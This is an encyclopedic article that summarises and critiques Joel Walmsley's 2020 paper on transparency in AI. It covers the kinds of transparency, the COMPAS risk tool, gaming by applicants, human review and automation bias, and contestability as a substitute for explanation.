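# Joel Walmsley's "Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency"

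## The paper and the problem it addresses

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020) is a paper by Joel Walmsley, a philosopher at University College Cork, about the demand that people be able to see how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work. Walmsley distinguishes between the kinds of demands called "transparency" and argues that openness about a system's inner workings is often impossible. For those cases, he tentatively proposes that people should instead have the means to challenge a decision even when nobody can explain it.

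The journal *AI & Society* received Walmsley's manuscript on 6 January 2020, published it online on 8 September 2020 and printed it in June 2021 (volume 36, pages 585–595) as an "Open Forum" piece. According to the University College Cork staff profile *Joel Vincent Walmsley*, the author joined the philosophy department there in 2006 and works on AI and theories of scientific explanation. Walmsley's web page *Research* lists an earlier book, *Mind and Machine* (2012), and a short article for the magazine *The Actuary*, "Crystal Clear: AI and Transparency", published in March 2020 while the journal was still considering the longer paper.

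### Why the demand arose

Calls for transparency had appeared in official documents by 2020, including the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and the European Union's data protection law. Walmsley attributes their timing to the combination of machine learning, very large data sets, and people's growing willingness to rely on computers' recommendations.

In older AI, which the philosopher John Haugeland called "Good Old Fashioned AI", a person writes the rules and the computer applies them. A bank's program might refuse any applicant whose debts exceed half of their income. Anyone who has the code can find that rule, apply it to the applicant's figures and get the same result. The applicant may not understand programming, but nothing about the system prevents someone from explaining the decision to them. Walmsley agrees with the philosopher Scott Robbins that such a program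 stays opaque only if the institution behind it wants to hide how it decides.

In machine learning, the computer works out the rules instead of a programmer. People supply data, such as the records of past borrowers, and the computer finds a mapping from those records to an outcome such as repayment. This lets it pick up patterns that nobody had noticed, but because it adjusts the rules step by step as it processes more data, even the developers can lose track of how the system works. A learned mapping becomes opaque when it has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow, whereas a person can read a learned formula with two or three weights as easily as a hand-written one.

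Walmsley describes big data in the usual way, as growth in the velocity, volume and variety of data, much of which users of social media and search engines hand over for free. The data sets are too large for a person to survey, even with a spreadsheet. Companies use the patterns in them to choose advertisements and films, and to estimate whether somebody will repay a loan or commit a crime.

The remaining development is psychological, and the evidence for it is more mixed than the paper suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They measured how far people moved:

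weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 183 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 173 has a weight on advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Those who were told that the figure came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, and those who were told that it came from an algorithm gave it 0.45. Both descriptions were true, since the figure was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The gap appeared again when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.21 against 0.37) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.26 against 0.38).

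In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus pay. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. By contrast, seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person, which made their estimates less accurate. These results matter for transparency because the participants who followed the algorithm had learned almost nothing about how it worked.

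Walmsley writes that these results seem to reverse an older distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called "algorithm aversion", and treats them as a sign of increasing trust. That reading goes beyond the 2019 experiments, which were not designed to track changes in attitudes over the years. Logg and colleagues say their findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because participants in the 2015 studies also preferred the algorithm, or had no preference, until they saw it make mistakes. The two sets of results differ in what people had seen of the algorithm's performance.

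Later research makes it even harder to generalise about trust. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that people often preferred to have an algorithm decide, and that their preference depended more on what they stood to gain or lose with each option than on which was more accurate. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21), with large differences between domains. Another meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, covers more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary (2025), it found that people favour AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for attention to the individual. Sales forecasting meets both conditions, but medical diagnosis and parole, the kinds of decision that worry Walmsley most, probably do not.

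The claim that "we trust them preferentially" is therefore too strong as a description of people in general, but Walmsley's argument does not depend on it. A loan applicant has an interest in how the bank's software works because the bank relies on it, whether or not the applicant trusts it.

### Why opacity matters morally

People use plenty of technology that they do not understand, and Walmsley does not object to that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that one can predict what a device will do without knowing its physics, either from its purpose or by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. This is good enough as long as the device works and its hidden workings make no moral, political or commercial difference. A bad film recommendation only wastes an evening, but a wrong prediction about job performance, creditworthiness or crime can deprive somebody of their livelihood or liberty,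 and the hidden workings behind it may include a prejudice.

Google Translate is the paper's simplest example of how a program can pick up a prejudice. The Turkish pronoun "o" covers both "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to choose. Until shortly before Walmsley wrote, the program used "he" when translating the Turkish for "o is a doctor" and "o is an engineer", and "she" for the sentences about a nurse and a cook. It had learned the stereotype from millions of bilingual texts on the web, without any programmer deciding that it should. Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental tool for shortlisting job applicants, which made the news in 2018. The company had trained the tool on the CVs of past applicants and employees, most of them men, and it came to mark down CVs with keywords relating to women.

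Both cases show that bias can arise without a biased designer. Walmsley concedes that they are weaker evidence for the importance of seeing inside a system, because the training data make it fairly easy to see what went wrong, so neither case is particularly opaque. People noticed the faults, and Google responded by offering several translations, while Amazon scrapped its tool. Walmsley takes this as an early hint of the paper's later proposal, that being able to object to an output may achieve some of what people expect from transparency.

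A less familiar moral worry is "epistemic injustice", a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced in 2007 for wronging somebody in their capacity as a knower. Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice, from hermeneutical injustice, in which a person cannot make sense of an experience, or convey it to others, because the concepts for it are missing. Walmsley sees a risk of both in digital symptom checkers, programs that question patients and suggest a diagnosis. Patients may discount a doctor's opinion simply because the doctor is human. And a patient who has to report a complaint through a fixed series of menus may be unable to express, or even recognise, what is unusual about it, which can also make the diagnosis worse.

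Neither application fits easily. The doctor's case depends on a general preference for algorithms, which research since 2019 does not support, and it differs considerably from the prejudices of race, class and gender that Fricker's account usually concerns. The patient's case is more convincing, but the fault is in the questions the program asks, and a full explanation of how it computes a diagnosis from the answers would not change the menus. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* describes a mechanism more closely connected to opacity. Profiling places each person in a separate informational environment, and people who cannot compare their experiences find it harder to develop a shared concept of what is happening to them. On that account, a lack of visibility is part of the injury, because people cannot report a harm they are unable to name.

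### COMPAS

Walmsley's recurring example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant, that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. It calculates a risk score from answers to 137 standard questions, such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the person has moved in the past year. Courts and parole boards in several US states have used the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and release. The tool's appeal is its speed, the number of factors it can consider, and the hope that it will remove judges' personal biases. Walmsley quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who call its effect on officials an "aura of objectivity".

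Journalists at ProPublica tested that objectivity in 2016 by comparing scores with what people later did. Among those who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. The opposite error, a lower-risk label for someone who later reoffended, was more common for white people. Walmsley suggests that the disparity possibly comes from historical data that reflect the prejudices of the US justice system.

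Unequal error rates can also arise when groups reoffend at different rates, and this underlies the dispute over fairness and accuracy to which the paper refers. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A tool labels 50 people in A as high risk, of whom 35 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 14 reoffend. In both groups, the high-risk label is right 70% of the time and catches 70% of those who reoffend. Yet the tool wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (30%), and only 6 of the 80 in B (7.5%). Bringing those two figures together would require making the tool less accurate or letting the label mean different things for different groups. A gap in error rates therefore does not prove that a formula is prejudiced, though this does not clear COMPAS of bias, because the recorded reoffending rates may themselves reflect biased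 policing.

Walmsley argues that nobody can judge such a trade-off without knowing how the system works, because one needs to know how much a characteristic like race contributes to the result. He is right that measuring race's contribution to the calculation requires this knowledge, but ProPublica worked out the error rates without it, using scores and outcomes while the formula remained secret.

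The other complaints about COMPAS concern its accuracy and defendants' ability to challenge it. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that its predictions were not significantly better than those of people with no relevant training. This weakens the usual excuse for opacity, that an opaque system can find patterns people would miss. The company treats the calculation as a trade secret and does not open it to public audit. In some cases, courts have not let defendants challenge the score the way they could confront and cross-examine a human witness. When Walmsley wrote, lawyers were still debating whether this violates due process, the guarantee of a fair legal procedure.

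A defendant may be unable to learn how a score came about because the owner withholds the formula or because the formula is too complicated for anyone to follow. A legislature or a court can deal with secrecy by making disclosure a condition of use, but disclosure alone does little about complexity. Walmsley introduces COMPAS as a machine-learning system, and the paper's general argument is about complexity, but its evidence about COMPAS concerns secrecy. Walmsley does not show that the way the tool combines 137 answers is beyond human understanding. It may be, and trade secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out. On this evidence, COMPAS belongs with the hand-written programs that an institution chooses to keep opaque. It is therefore an awkward main example for a proposal about cases where transparency is impossible, since a court could refuse to use the score until the company shows how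 it is calculated.

### Later use of the paper

Walmsley returned to several of these themes in a book chapter, *Computer says no* (2023), where he uses Fricker's concepts to examine biased translation and CV screening and recommends thinking of people and AI as collaborators instead of competitors. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites the 2020 paper for its proposal that people can challenge outputs they do not fully understand. But it treats appeals procedures and tools for outside oversight as ways to achieve transparency, whereas Walmsley offers the possibility of a challenge as a replacement for it.

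## The kinds of transparency and how far each can be achieved

Whether the chance to object can replace transparency depends on what people want when they ask for transparency. Walmsley distinguishes two kinds. Outward transparency is openness towards developers, users and the media about a system's purposes, abilities and use. Functional transparency is openness about how the system works inside. He does not draw the line sharply, since one case can involve both, but he thinks outward transparency is mostly easy to provide and functional transparency mostly hard.

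Walmsley's main official source is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. One page of the guidelines has a passage for each kind of transparency he distinguishes.

### Outward transparency

One kind of outward transparency concerns the values behind a system. The philosopher of science Kevin Elliott argues that in many fields scientists cannot keep value judgements out of their work, and should therefore state their assumptions so that others can allow for them. Walmsley asks the same of AI developers. A lender's software might aim to avoid defaults or to maximise profit, and an applicant could reasonably want to know which. The expert group asks for "business model transparency", meaning explanations of a system's design and of the reasons for using it. Walmsley distinguishes openness about a system's values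 from the idea that openness is itself a value.

Another kind of transparency is an honest account of what a system can do. In October 2019, *New Scientist* announced on Twitter that new simulations could "model every conceivable social interaction", which wildly exaggerated the research it was advertising. The expert group wants developers to tell users about a system's limitations and accuracy in a way that suits how the system is used.

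The remaining kind of outward transparency is telling people that they are dealing with a machine. When Walmsley wrote, the airline Aer Lingus used a chatbot to answer direct messages on Twitter. The chatbot asked customers for their booking reference, flight number and dates before passing them to a human, and disclosed that it was a bot only if someone asked. The expert group holds that people have a right to know from the start that they are dealing with a machine, and two British research councils included a similar rule in their "principles of robotics".

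### Two questions about one score

Philosophers call a particular instance a token and its general kind a type. Suppose COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, gives a prisoner seeking parole a score of 80%. The prisoner may ask how the program got that score from their own 137 answers, which is a request for token functional transparency. They may also request type functional transparency by asking how the program weighs answers about housing against answers about education or family, whoever is answering.

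An invented tool, much simpler than COMPAS, shows how the two are related:

score = 20 + 10 × (earlier arrests) + 15 (if a parent went to jail) + 5 × (house moves in the past year)

A prisoner with three arrests, a jailed parent and three moves scores 20 + 30 + 15 + 15 = 80. Anyone who has the formula and the answers can explain the score, so here the type explanation yields the token explanation. The type explanation cannot be worked out from the token one, because a prisoner who learns that three arrests added 30 points still does not know whether a fourth would add another ten.

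Walmsley writes that a token explanation follows "straightforwardly" from a satisfactory type explanation once we know the person's answers. This is true only if the type explanation is complete, and a list of relative weights may not be. Suppose the tool adds five points per move for prisoners under 25 and nothing for older ones. If half of all moves are by prisoners under 25, a move adds 2.5 points on average, which is wrong for every prisoner. A learned model can contain thousands of interactions like this one between age and moves, in which case no short list of weights describes it.

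He also thinks that a token explanation is sometimes possible without a type explanation, for instance when a person scored especially high on a handful of key measures. But somebody has to know that these measures are key for a person like this one, so the explanation still needs some knowledge of the general rule, though much less than all of it. Some questions arise only at the level of types, such as whether a parole tool should count postcodes at all, which people can debate without looking at anybody's score. The expert group conflates the two levels when it asks developers to document the data and algorithms and adds that the same applies to the system's decisions.

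The distinction matters for detecting bias. If a tool gives 1,000 people an 80% risk of reoffending and only 600 of them reoffend, a statistician can show that the score is too high and whether the error falls mainly on one racial group. A single prisoner who does not reoffend is not evidence of an error, because a correct score of 80% implies that one in five will not. An official can nearly always find a respectable reason for a single decision, too. ProPublica's work on COMPAS showed that the statistical test does not require functional transparency, but somebody has to collect the data. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, point out that supervisory agencies with limited access struggle to detect structural discrimination because personalised outcomes are scattered across many people.

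### What the classification leaves out

Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, cite Walmsley's classification and place all of it under reflective transparency, one of the two halves of their own. Reflective transparency means being able to see into a system. It covers information about algorithms and data, but also the material side of AI (such as energy use, mining and labour) and the changes a technology causes in its users, such as the effect of satellite navigation on people's ability to find their way. Walmsley could perhaps put the material facts under outward transparency, but changes in users have no obvious place in his scheme.

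The other half, transparency-in-use, is almost the opposite. A tool has it when the user stops noticing it and attends only to the task, as a practised driver attends to the road and not the steering wheel. The two can conflict, as with the Aer Lingus chatbot. The more smoothly the conversation runs, the less the customer thinks about what is on the other end, and the notice that Walmsley and the expert group want would draw the customer's attention back to it.

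### Complexity

Walmsley doubts that people can fully explain systems that learn their own rules. He expects a rough account at most, which he compares to the philosopher Carl Hempel's "explanation sketch". For Hempel, a full explanation derives an event from general laws and the conditions at the time. For example, a car radiator cracks overnight because it was full of water, the temperature fell below freezing, and water expands when it freezes. In the parole case, the formula takes the place of the laws, and the conditions are the prisoner's answers. A sketch indicates both only roughly, such as "mainly your arrests, and your unstable housing".

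People often accept sketches like this from historians and from each other. Hempel accepted them too, provided that further research could fill them in and show whether they were right. If a system is so complex that nobody can fill in the sketch, the prisoner cannot tell an accurate sketch from a convenient story.

Some research on large language models has gone further than a sketch. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal representation of Texas became active before the model produced "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This experiment supports a token explanation of the model's answer. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight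 into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it missed part of the computation. A collection of such explanations would still fall far short of a general account of how the model works.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the assumption that complexity is unavoidable. Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can read, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Rudin's example is a short list of rules for the task that COMPAS performs. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A prisoner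 can check them in seconds and see that being young and male counts against a person.

Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as questionnaire answers, and weaker for photographs, whose pixels mean nothing on their own. But most of Walmsley's worries concern questionnaires, loan files and CVs. For decisions where transparency is unavailable, he considers banning opaque systems, limiting them to low-stakes uses, and letting people opt out or contest the results. He does not ask whether a readable model would have worked equally well. An institution that gives complexity as its reason for using an opaque system should have to answer that question first.

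### Gaming

A further objection is that people will cheat if they know the rules. Walmsley's example is a job applicant who types "Oxford" or "Cambridge" into a CV in invisible white text because the screening software favours those universities. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) reports the same worry among officials who worked on models for detecting tax fraud. They feared that the models would become less useful if their weights were public. One organisation also kept individual risk profiles from its own auditors, in case they tailored their investigations to the profiles.

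The objection applies to some criteria much more than to others. An applicant who pays off debts because a lender penalises debt has become a better borrower, so the lender loses nothing. A prisoner cannot change whether a parent went to jail, and can only lie about it. Disclosure does damage when a criterion is easy to fake and does not itself affect the outcome, as with the white text.

Even then the damage may be limited. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that judges people by two features, one that makes them more valuable and another that is only correlated with value and is very easy to fake. Once the firm publishes its rule, everyone fakes the second feature, so it no longer distinguishes between them. But people may then put more effort into the first, and under some conditions the firm ends up better off than if it had kept the rule secret. A lender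 can also disclose only part of what it knows. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (2022) proposes publishing anonymous examples of successful and unsuccessful applicants, chosen so that borderline cases stay uncertain. Applicants get a fair idea of how the model works but can't be confident that a small false change will alter the decision. None of these worries justifies keeping a formula from a judge or an auditor who isn't applying for anything.

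### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that requiring explanations from machine learning would make machine learning pointless. He takes the purpose of the requirement to be letting a human accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. Suppose a program turns down a loan and lists its reasons. If they are that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, a bank employee will reject the decision, because those considerations are unacceptable. If they are the applicant's debts and rent, the employee will let it stand. To judge the reasons, the employee must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, Robbins says, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

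The last step does not follow. The employee may know that income, debt and rent are relevant without knowing how much each should count, and machine learning is good at estimating that from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. Robbins concedes that an explanation can turn up something new. If a diagnostic program relied on a particular eye colour, doctors could test whether the link was real and, if so, add it to a conventional program. Machine learning would then have done something useful, and the result would be a readable rule of the sort Rudin recommends.

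This reply does not refute another part of Robbins's argument. He holds that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it can do, not on what makes the decision. In his example, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest detected 93% of cases, while human operators detected 73%, and he sees no reason to give up the program because its results cannot be explained. He thinks refusing a loan does require an explanation, so he would not use machine learning for that at all. Walmsley uses the catch-22 but rejects this conclusion, since he wants to allow opaque systems in weighty decisions as long as people can contest the results.

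Robbins also thinks the explanation is owed mainly to the person using the system, because that person has to control it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, disagrees. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. Cheon thinks this duty is owed both to the people who make decisions, because explicability supports their autonomy, and to the people affected, because it gives them grounds for trusting those decisions.

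### The double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge who refuses parole gives reasons, but nobody asks for an account of the judge's brain, and hunches that the judge never mentions may have strongly influenced the decision. On this view, everyday reasons should be enough from a machine as well. A report by the British Psychological Society (BPS) describes research that reaches a similar conclusion and adds that strict demands could be harmful when the algorithm is more accurate than the human. COMPAS does not meet that condition, because it did no significantly better than untrained people.

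The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency for machines and people. One of their examples is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. In everyday terms, the plane's automatic stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This is accurate but doesn't help anyone prevent another crash. The useful explanation is that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. Engineers can inspect and change a design far more easily than anyone can inspect or rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are therefore more responsible for what their machines do and should by default demand more transparency from them. They allow that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can outweigh this default.

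Walmsley also doubts that every system can meet even the human standard. An image classifier may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel values that people have no word for, in which case its decision can't be explained by everyday reasons.

Holding AI and humans to the same standard would still not excuse COMPAS, because no one would be satisfied with a parole board member who said "80%" and declined to say more. Walmsley uses the comparison with humans only to argue against requiring full functional transparency. It works for that purpose, but it doesn't support a system that gives no reasons.

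### Whether outward transparency is easy

Walmsley says that developers can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest. This is plainly right for a chatbot, since one sentence at the start of the conversation is enough to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Being transparent about values is harder. The philosopher Rune Nyrup distinguishes between disclosing the values that shaped a design and disclosing how the system is likely to affect the things people care about. Developers can usually disclose the values behind a design when they decide what the system should aim at. If they measure a "good employee" by sales figures, they can say so and explain why. But the developers of one American health program used past spending on care as a measure of need, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients.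 Stating the developers' intentions would not have revealed this. A skin cancer classifier learned to associate rulers with malignancy because doctors more often put one next to a malignant growth when photographing it. Its developers could not have disclosed this before they discovered it.

*Transparency for AI systems* also starts from the problem that knowing how people built a system is not enough to predict its properties. It proposes that developers disclose which values they considered and how well the finished system realises them. This is a better target, but developers need to test the system, as well as be honest, to report how well it realises those values.

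Companies also withhold much that they do know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like chatbots, on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is. Without that disclosure, companies fall short on Walmsley's second kind of outward transparency, the honest account of abilities.

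The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Developers could state these facts about the inside of a system in one line, so whether transparency is outward or functional does not determine how easy it is to achieve.

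Work from 2026 gives a similar picture, though some information that seems to be withheld is in fact published in another document. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined the model cards (short documents that accompany a release) of 26 code-writing models. None filled in the field for carbon emissions, although some of the technical papers contained evidence on emissions. When the audit included documents other than the cards, the share of items with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. Demand from users does not seem to help, since *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found practically no relation between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its card documents it.

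AI developers now disclose some information privately rather than to the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that new rules in California, New York and the European Union provide for periodic private reports from developers of the most advanced models. Partnership on AI (2026) warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that companies increasingly share information privately, and that this cannot create the trust that public disclosure does. A person whom an AI system has turned down will never see a confidential report, though a regulator can act on it.

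## Contesting a decision instead of explaining it

People who never learn how a system turned them down can still object to the result. Walmsley's proposal starts from this observation, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want functional transparency because it helps to secure fairness, justice and impartiality.
2. For some systems, functional transparency is out of reach.
3. A person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it.
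4. The possibility of such challenges also helps to secure fairness, justice and impartiality.
5. Therefore, where functional transparency is out of reach, contestability may take its place.

Walmsley offers his conclusion "tentatively" and makes no concrete proposals for designing or regulating contestable systems. He credits the idea to earlier researchers, including Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning system for psychotherapy, and Marco Almada, who coined the phrase "contestability by design".

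The third premise is plausible. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a debt they have already repaid, they can contest the refusal with a receipt, without knowing the bank's formula. The fourth premise is weaker, because an objection makes a decision fairer only if somebody judges the objection correctly. Walmsley says that people can contest an output as inaccurate or unfair without transparency, but also that nobody can weigh accuracy against fairness without it. Whoever judges the objection may have to weigh the two. In such cases the proposal still requires transparency, but for the person judging the objection rather than the person making it.

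Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, whom Walmsley cites, are also less willing than he is to do without explanations. In *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), they want professionals to be able to question a system while they work with it, as a lawyer might question software that sorts documents for a trial. They endorse Hirsch and colleagues' design principles, including the principle that users should be able to trace a prediction back and dispute the reasoning behind it. Contestability in this sense includes a good deal of functional transparency and is meant for the expert using the tool. Walmsley drops the transparency and extends contestability to the defendant.

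### Human review

The simplest way to make an opaque system contestable is to have a person make the final decision. In Walmsley's example, a judge treats the COMPAS score as one piece of evidence, alongside the judge's own view and any objections to the score from the defendant's lawyers. Walmsley recognises that review takes time and that reviewers have their own biases. He does not discuss whether reviewers will disagree with the system's output often enough, although he worries elsewhere in the paper that people trust algorithms too readily.

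Some experiments suggest that they won't. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share from 82.3% to 45.5%. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

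Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a test in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with a tool that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their first answer when the tool disagreed. In another study the paper discusses, 181 professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

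The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. But 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure.

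Good design can make human review more effective. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people checking default judgments, which courts issue when the defendant has not responded. The tool pointed reviewers to the relevant passages, and they became 6% more accurate while spending over 25% less time on each requirement. Reviewers can check cited passages in a way they can't check a bare risk score. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions and found the effect its title describes. If review works best when the system provides something like an explanation, it is least reliable in the cases for which Walmsley recommends it.

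Bias is a separate difficulty. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose whom to interview from candidates of different races, four of whom were equally qualified. When the AI's recommendations were biased, people's choices showed the same bias. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, and sometimes overrode the fair system because of their own discriminatory preferences. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that fairness requires more than a human check.

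Most of these experiments tested people who saw a recommendation and then decided. None tested an appeal, in which the affected person tells the reviewer what is wrong. An objection points the reviewer to a particular error, so it may improve the review. A human in the loop lets a prisoner contest a decision only if the prisoner can also address that human, but Walmsley treats human review and appeal as the same arrangement.

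Walmsley counts it as an advantage that the law could hold the reviewer responsible for the decision even when the system is opaque. Holding the reviewer responsible for a mistake is fair only if they had a real chance of noticing it. Mulligan and colleagues warn that automation can take control away from professionals and still leave them with the blame.

### Feedback during development

Developers can also ask people what they think of a system before anyone depends on it. Walmsley suggests asking users how accurate and fair it is, then using their answers to adjust it and to set standards for other developers. Developers can do this with opaque systems, because people can judge a sample of outputs without seeing how they were calculated. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, a 2025 paper on public services that takes up his proposal, describes workshops in Finland where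 residents discussed what they would need to trust an algorithm that decided on subsidies. The paper reports that their answers shaped design guidelines, including a call for human review.

Walmsley writes that such feedback could produce algorithms "that are perceived as fair", which is a lower standard than fairness. A focus group of bankers who share a prejudice will approve of a system that reflects it. The people consulted may also differ from those the system later judges; prisoners, for example, are seldom asked to help design them. The consultation ends before the system makes any real decisions, so it can prevent some bad ones but gives nobody a way to challenge one. It is therefore better described as participation in design than as contestability.

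### Objections as an error signal

Walmsley's most ambitious suggestion is that the system should learn from being contested. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. His example is Spotify's radio function, which suggests songs that the listener can like or dislike. A very simple program of this kind could keep an estimate of how much a listener enjoys folk music and update it after each song:

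new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.6, the step size is 0.1 and a dislike counts as a reward of 0, one dislike lowers the estimate to 0.54. After enough dislikes, the program stops suggesting folk songs, even if it never explains why it suggested them and the listener never says what was wrong with them. Walmsley proposes treating a contested decision the same way, as a sign that the system has made a mistake.

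Walmsley concedes that parole is a harder case because it is adversarial. Spotify and its listeners both want good recommendations, so a dislike is usually sincere. A defendant gains from a lower score whether or not the present one is correct, and none will complain that a score is too low, so a system that learned directly from defendants' objections would just learn to give low scores.

Walmsley therefore suggests using other signals, such as how often parole boards override the system, how many of its predictions prove wrong, and whether borrowers repay loans it predicted they would default on. These signals depend less on the interests of the person judged, but he does not mention that they are incomplete, because nobody observes what a prisoner who stayed in prison would have done if released.

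As an invented example, suppose a tool rates 100 prisoners as low risk and 100 as high risk, and the board releases only those rated low risk. Ten of those released reoffend, and 60 of those kept in prison would have committed no crime. The tool has made 70 mistakes, but the records show only the ten in which it was too lenient, so training on those records makes it stricter. Suppose it now recommends keeping 20 of the 100 people it would previously have rated low risk, five of whom would have reoffended. Recorded mistakes fall from ten to five, but the board now keeps 75 people in prison who would have committed no crime, up from 60, so the total number of mistakes rises from 70 to 80.

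Lending has the same gap, since a bank cannot find out whether someone would have repaid a loan that it refused. Overrides close part of the gap, because when a board releases a prisoner against the tool's advice, we can see what the prisoner does next. But boards will choose the prisoners who seem safest to them, whose behaviour is weak evidence about the rest. And if board members defer to the tool, they will rarely override it, and the system will count the lack of overrides as evidence that its scores are good.

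Even if objections revealed a tool's errors perfectly, they would mainly help other people. A listener who dislikes a song soon hears a better one, but a prisoner whose successful objection improves the tool benefits only if someone also reopens the case.

### Transparency as a means and as an end

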